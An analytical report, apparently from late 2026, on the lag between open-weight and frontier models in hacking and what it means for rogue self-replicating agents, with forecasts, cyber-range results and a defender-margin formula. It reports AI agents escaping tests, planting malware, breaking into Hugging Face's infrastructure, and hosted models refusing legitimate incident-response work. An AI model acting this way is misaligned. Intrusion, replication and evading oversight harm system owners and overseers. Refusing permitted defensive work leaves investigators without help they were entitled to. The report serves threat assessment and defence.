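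In the compute model, too, the lag can shrink without open developers gaining on their rivals. If G rises from 10 to 20 and the compute gap stays tenfold, the lag without copying falls from 12 months to 9.2, because everyone's compute is growing faster and a tenfold increase takes less time.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's scores also suggest that open-weight models are catching up with the frontier, if Moonshot's own tests can be trusted. Metro Libre reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just below Claude Opus 5.5 and well above GPT-6 Astra. There is reason for caution, though, because SemiAnalysis's staff still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 may beat it on the firm's composite of benchmarks.

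### The case for divergence

The opposing argument, that the lag will grow, is based on compute. American companies are building data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars, while Chinese developers have trouble getting chips. If compute largely determines ability, the gap should widen as these data centres come into use. Z.ai's Tang Jie has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reports that the lag grew slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, although its two estimates used different procedures.

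Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, gives a different reason for a lasting gap. The best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open models remain in what it calls "perpetual catch-up". It expects open models to stay closest in programming, where developers have plenty of public code and can check automatically whether a solution works. Hacking has some of the same advantages, because developers can test whether an exploit works, but there is no similarly quick test of whether an agent can survive for weeks on a hostile network.

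Both sides accept that open models will keep following the frontier. They disagree about whether copying can offset a growing gap in compute, and the chip restrictions and distillation defences of autumn 2026 will test this. A reasonable forecast is that open models will trail by 3 to 9 months in general ability at the end of 2027, most likely 4 to 6. The range allows for another release as strong as Kimi K3.1 Pro and for a serious setback among Chinese developers. The lag in hacking will probably be a few months longer, because at least one leading open developer now deliberately limits that ability.

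### A dated forecast that came true early

A forecast is easier to check if it specifies an event and a date. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company network. If open models trail by 4 to 10 months, the first open model to complete it should do so between August 2026 and February 2027.

It happened slightly earlier. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 had completed the attack in one of ten runs. Moonshot had planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that it later published them. If Moonshot kept to that schedule, an agent could have had a model with this ability less than four months after Mythos Preview appeared.

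One completion in ten runs is weak evidence of reliability, since the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 0.3% to 45%. Even a model that succeeds 3% of the time has a 26% chance of completing the attack at least once in ten tries, so a first completion can easily be luck. Kimi K3 was much further behind on average progress than on first completion.

A stricter forecast would require an open model to complete the attack in at least six of ten runs. The best closed models had done so by July 2026. If the same lags hold, an open model would do so by some time between November 2026 and May 2027. No published test seems to show that one has done so yet.

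Anthropic's tests provide another check on the forecast. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that open models with exploit-building ability like Mythos Preview's had arrived, five months after Mythos Preview was announced. They were arguing that GLM-5.3's release was dangerous, but a five-month lag is within the forecast range.

### The next test, and what should change the forecast

"The Last Ones" is no longer hard enough to track progress at the frontier. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results on a better-protected simulated network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Both of OpenAI's Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had switched off the models' hacking safeguards.

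The models had to take administrative control of the Windows systems in a company's research network. They formed hypotheses about its defences, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

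OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. With a lag of 4 to 10 months, an open model should solve Zero Energy between January and July 2027. Epoch AI's figure of 6 to 7 months for hacking narrows that to March or April. The count could start before September, because AISI has not yet published results for other laboratories' models.

The test could become harder or easier, which would shift the date. A faulty router setting gave the models better access than AISI intended, and fixing it would make the task harder. The network also runs software from before September 2026. As researchers publish details of flaws fixed in newer versions, later models could learn about them in training and find the task easier. Overall, the chance that an open model solves Zero Energy at least once in ten runs by the end of July 2027 is perhaps slightly better than even, provided that AISI tests the leading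 ones.

The following observations should change a forecast of the lag.

| Observation | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| No open model beats Kimi K3.1 Pro by March 2027 | The general lag has reached six months |
| Several Chinese developers postpone their main models | Longer, probably because of chips |
| A Chinese developer trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Shorter, because the compute gap may be narrowing |
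| China requires case-by-case approval for open weights | About six months in general ability, unless American developers speed up |
| Independent tests find Kimi K3.1 Pro no better at hacking than GLM-5.3 | Longer in hacking |
| An open model solves Zero Energy before March 2027 | Less than six months in hacking |
| Closed developers keep their best models private for longer | Shorter as measured from release, with no change to the ceiling |

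A very large open model could shorten the lag without helping most rogue agents. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times. If Alibaba published the weights of one, the lag might shrink, but the model would need about two to four times as much memory as Kimi K3. An agent that can't run Kimi K3 would gain nothing until someone distilled the new model into a smaller one.

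## What the lag means for the threat of rogue replication

Closed models reach each new ability first, so defenders can have it before rogue agents do. If a closed model starts building exploits in April and the best open model follows in September, software owners have five months to fix the flaws a rogue agent would use. But the lag alone doesn't guarantee that people can contain any agent that runs on open weights. Defenders also have to use the better models, act on what they find before open models catch up, and gain a large enough advantage to stop the agents.

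### The case for containment

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models. If open models trail by about 6.5 months in hacking, closed models can complete hacking tasks roughly 2.6 times as long as open models can, so defenders can look for flaws that a rogue agent can't yet find.

Defenders have already used one such window. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not sell it. Instead, Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. That figure counts flaws found, and fixing them takes longer.

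Defenders don't have to secure every server, because a population of agents shrinks if each copy makes, on average, fewer than one new copy before someone shuts it down. Finding copies sooner can therefore make up for some badly secured servers. If defenders find copies in five days instead of ten, each copy can make half as many attempts, so twice as large a share of servers must be badly secured for the population to keep growing.

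Weaker agents should also fail first, where people can see them. METR has found that agents improve fairly smoothly and rarely do as well in real use as on benchmarks, so the first rogue agents would probably be clumsy. Agents had already caused trouble outside their tests by August 2026, when AISI and OpenAI disclosed several new cases. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent faked identities to plant malware and another broke into a real website.

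However, these agents were running in tests, where the operators had records of what happened and could examine them. Nobody keeps such records for an agent that runs on its own weights, and its failures might look like ordinary crime. Progress may also be less smooth than METR found. Mythos Preview showed one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and if an open model made a similar jump, there might be few clumsy failures to learn from.

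### Defenders without the best models

A better model helps only the defenders who use it. A defender's lead over the agent is the number of months open models trail closed ones, minus the number of months the defender takes to adopt a new closed model after its release. With a lag of 6.5 months, a hospital that takes nine months to adopt a new security tool is 2.5 months behind the agent.

Some defenders can't get the best models. Restricted models such as Mythos often cost more and are harder to obtain, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Access can also end suddenly. The South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 worldwide in June 2026 after the US government blocked foreign access to it. Any company that relied on Fable 5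 for its defences had to find another model.

Being shut out of Mythos may hurt defenders less than it seems. Axios notes that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without such models, and that OpenAI made its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive. Open models also help defenders. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai, when it launched GLM-5.3, argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too.

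### What happened at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, the model-hosting company Hugging Face disclosed that a system of autonomous AI agents had broken into part of its production infrastructure. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in its dataset-processing software, then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes a later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

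The company's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort alerts, detected the intrusion. To work out what the agents had done, staff first sent the recorded attack commands to frontier models through commercial APIs. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Fortune (2026), the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

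The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers, where it helped them decipher most of the encrypted attack code. Hugging Face estimates that using AI cut the analysis from days to hours. Running the model in-house also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, on the company's systems.

Hugging Face didn't know at the time which model had attacked it. OpenAI later said the attackers were a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. The case for containment depends on the defender having the better model, but here the attackers were frontier models and the defender analysed the attack with an open-weight model.

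The incident shows that a hosted model's filters can stop defenders from using their advantage just when they need it, and that an open model can do useful defensive work against more capable attackers. GLM-5.2 analysed logs, but the staff removed the intruders by closing the weaknesses, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials. The incident isn't evidence of how well open models attack, since the attackers used closed models.

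Hugging Face advises other defenders to test a capable model on their own hardware before an incident, and says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Providers could also approve investigators in advance. A small company may lack the hardware to run GLM-5.2 and would then have to use a weaker model, as would a rogue agent with poor hardware.

### Why finding flaws is not enough

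The owner of a network has to deal with every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that works. Better models help both sides find flaws, but defenders then have to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine. Attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw, as GLM-5.3 did to build its Firefox exploits. In April, Chmura expected attacks on known but unpatched flaws to increase over the following months.

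Many owners never install the fix. A commentator in SecureWorld's *Alert* says companies seldom patch security cameras, door controls and building-ventilation systems, and often don't know they have them. In 2025, a network of hijacked devices called Kimwolf included more than 1.8 million Android devices, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on such devices to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off.

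The lag also offers no protection against attacks that need less ability than open models already have. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals gain more from GLM-5.2 than from a restricted model because they can run it privately and use it at many stages of an attack. They can also supervise the agents occasionally, so the model doesn't need to work alone for weeks. These attacks may force companies to improve their defences before fully autonomous agents arrive.

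### A ceiling that never falls

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy. The best open model ever released therefore sets the ceiling on what rogue agents running on open weights can do, and each stronger release raises that ceiling permanently.

New methods can also make old weights more capable. In early 2025, researchers showed that about a thousand worked examples were enough to teach an ordinary model to reason at length. Meta had published Llama 3.1 405B half a year earlier, so safety tests at its release could not have used that method.

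The harm an old model can do may still fall as defences improve. An exploit for a 2026 browser stops working once people update the browser, and a security team with newer tools may catch an agent that would have escaped it before. On machines whose owners never update them, the agent keeps whatever advantage it had when the model was released.

### METR's approach and the argument against it

METR treats rogue replication as one of two precursors to a possible AI takeover. The other is AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold. METR has not prioritized setting a specific ability threshold for rogue replication. Its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how it assesses the threat without one and suggests why one would be hard to set.

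METR measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for that model. It aggressively projected that OpenAI's models might reach 13 hours and 25 minutes within six months, by April 2026, and used 20 hours as an upper limit to allow for other ways of projecting the trend. An agent at that limit would still fail at least half the time on longer tasks, such as setting up software to run a model reliably when hardware breaks. It would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of up to about five hours.

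METR judged even this agent very unlikely to acquire, maintain and defend the resources that rogue replication needs. Avoiding police and fraud investigators takes more reliability than solving programming tasks, and agents do worse in messy settings than on benchmarks. Some agents that could solve hour-long programming tasks made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

METR doesn't need to know exactly how much ability replication requires if models are clearly too weak to do it. A numerical threshold would not be very useful without a better understanding of how test scores relate to real-world ability. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) includes this among its research aims. Testing the best closed models also covers open models, because an open model that trails them should be no better at replication unless it has been modified enough to close the gap.

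METR's November conclusion applied only to OpenAI's models and only until about May 2026. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours by February, close to METR's aggressive projection for OpenAI's models in April. The November conclusion therefore can't be used to determine what agents could do in December 2026.

The opposing argument is that watching the frontier isn't enough, because nobody has a plan for loss of control in open models. A laboratory that sees warning signs may not publish them, and researchers don't agree on which signs are serious enough to act on. Even if one laboratory warned others, another could publish its weights, and one sufficiently capable open model would be enough for a loss of control. Restrictions would have to apply almost everywhere, yet governments would have less than a year to negotiate and enforce them. Enforcing a ban on weights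 that people already have could require extreme surveillance.

Some of this fits what happened in 2026. OpenAI published an account of its agents' attack, but only after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion the week before.

OpenAI expects such incidents to become more common. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published GLM-5.3 under a permissive licence two weeks after warning about its hacking ability. No government prevented the release, although Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview more than four months earlier.

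The two sides differ mainly over whether a warning based on frontier models would lead to action in time. Neither needs to claim that the agents of 2025 could replicate in the wild. METR's tests are most useful if someone acts on the results before open-weight models catch up. The opposing argument assumes that governments can't move that fast, and the evidence so far favours that assumption.

People also disagree about how capable a rogue agent must be to do serious harm. METR looks for an agent that can reliably carry out complex operations while being pursued, which no public test has shown. Others counter that losing control of a single powerful agent could be catastrophic. People who focus on the laboratories add that well-controlled frontier models could defend against weaker rogue ones, though that depends on how many defenders use the frontier models.

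### A scenario for 2026 and what happened

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, May 2025) describes how rogue agents might spread in an alternative version of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress. In Ånestrand's version, a developer builds the first AI capable of rogue replication in early 2026, and about six months later somebody releases an open model that is also capable of it. Some people run the open model carelessly, and others deliberately send out copies, often with cryptocurrency to get them started.

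By November, about 100,000 instances are running. Of these, 70% try to earn money, 20% carry out cyberwarfare for states, 7% have miscellaneous goals and 3% are destructive. The number reaches about a million in early 2027, after a stolen frontier model leaks and gives the agents the ability that open models lacked.

| Scenario | Reported by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model capable of replicating appears in early 2026 | Opus 4.6, from February, could install an open model on a badly secured server |
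| An open model can do it by mid-2026 | Qwen3.6-27B and GLM-5.2 completed simplified tests |
| People launch rogue agents, carelessly or on purpose | No confirmed case of a self-sustaining agent |
| About 100,000 instances by November | No known population of any size |

The scenario was roughly right about when models would pass simplified tests, but there is no sign of the population of rogue agents it described. On 9 October 2026, Sourbut wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that agents had already broken into systems and broken out of their test environments, but that full escape was still hypothetical. Nothing published since appears to change that.

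The scenario is implausible, but not because of its growth rate. If people had launched 100 agents in early July, the population would have had to double about every two weeks to reach 100,000 by mid-November. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to spread faster than that.

The cost is a bigger problem. If each of the 100,000 instances needed its own H100, renting them at $2 an hour each would cost $144 million a month. Sharing or stealing GPUs would cut the bill, but cloud providers or the owners would probably notice use on that scale. The lack of reports is therefore good evidence against a population that large, but weak evidence against a few dozen agents.

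### Ability, motive, launch and detection

The agents can copy themselves to easy targets in a laboratory, but they may not be able to find enough such targets outside it or survive once people start hunting them.

They may also lack a motive to replicate. AISI had seen no model try to do so unprompted, but an agent doesn't need its own motive if someone tells it to replicate.

Perhaps nobody has seriously tried to launch a rogue agent. A criminal might prefer an agent that takes orders and hands over its earnings. But that could change in a day, and people have tried similar things before. Ånestrand mentions ChaosGPT, an early agent whose creator gave it the goal of destroying humanity.

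Finally, some agents may be running unrecognised because the owners of the machines take them for ordinary malware.

| What is missing | What investigators would expect to find | Effect of a shorter lag |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Launched agents that soon stop or lose their machines | Brings the threat forward |
| Motive | Agents that replicate when told to, but not otherwise | Little |
| Anyone to launch them | No attempts, even failed ones | Little |
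| Detection | Unexplained traffic or GPU use that later proves to be an agent | Little, unless better models also hide better |

The public record can't separate these explanations, because failed agents may also go unnoticed. The lag limits only what agents can do. If the lack of reported incidents is mainly because nobody has launched a rogue agent, the lag explains little of it, and we can't infer much about how well defenders would cope.

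### A procedure for assessing a threat

An assessor can estimate whether defences will be ready before a weight-holding agent gains a particular ability:

margin = (L − m + h) − (a + D)

L, m and h are the lag, modification and hardware terms from the ceiling formula, all in months. The term a is the time defenders wait for access to the closed model, or for someone to tell them about the flaws it found, and D is the time they then need to put their defences in place. A positive margin means the defences are ready first.

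1. Name the harmful ability precisely enough to test it.
2. Find the date on which a closed model first had it.
3. Add a range of lags, using results for that ability if they exist.
4. Subtract m and add h for the kind of agent in question.
5. Compare the resulting dates with the date when defences will be ready.

The estimated lag depends heavily on which ability is measured. According to Axios, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Claude Fable 5. An assessor who used only that test might conclude that open models had no lag in hacking.

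One example is the ability to build complete exploits for known flaws about as often as Mythos Preview does. The lag is 4 to 10 months, counted from 7 April 2026. An agent working alone might shorten the lag by up to one month through modification.

Hardware adds little to the lag for an agent that can get a few data-centre GPUs. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 160 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Four H100s could hold them, and renting those for 30 days would cost $5,760. An agent limited to one consumer graphics card would be another 3 to 9 months behind the frontier.

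The agent with data-centre GPUs should gain the ability 3 to 10 months after the start date, between 7 July 2026 and 7 February 2027. The agent on a consumer card should gain it after 6 to 19 months, between 7 October 2026 and 7 November 2027.

If Z.ai kept to its two-week delay, GLM-5.3's weights came out on 28 August, 4.7 months after the start date. As a precaution, this example assumes that the model matches Mythos Preview. The table compares that date and the earliest date in the forecast with the time three kinds of defender would need to prepare. These preparation times are illustrative assumptions.

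| Defender | a + D | Ready on | Compared with 7 July | Compared with 28 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early access, installs fixes quickly | 0 + 3 months | 7 July 2026 | Same day | 52 days early |
| Hears of the flaws after two months, installs fixes slowly | 2 + 4 months | 7 October 2026 | 92 days late | 40 days late |
| Owns devices that get no updates | No limit | Never | Never ready | Never ready |

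The lag was long enough for only one of the two defenders. A defender with a negative margin should plan for an agent that already has the ability, for instance by isolating machines that can't be patched and looking for intruders more often. Giving more defenders early access would also help, since each month sooner that a defender gets access adds a month to its margin.

The procedure can't yet estimate when open-weight models will have the ability that matters most, surviving for weeks while people hunt the agent. It counts from the date a closed model first shows an ability, and none has publicly shown this one. To get that date in time, testers would have to look for the ability in frontier models, and developers would have to publish a positive result quickly. If open-weight models trail by four months and modification recovers one of them, defenders have three months to prepare, and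 a developer that kept the result secret for that long would leave them no time.
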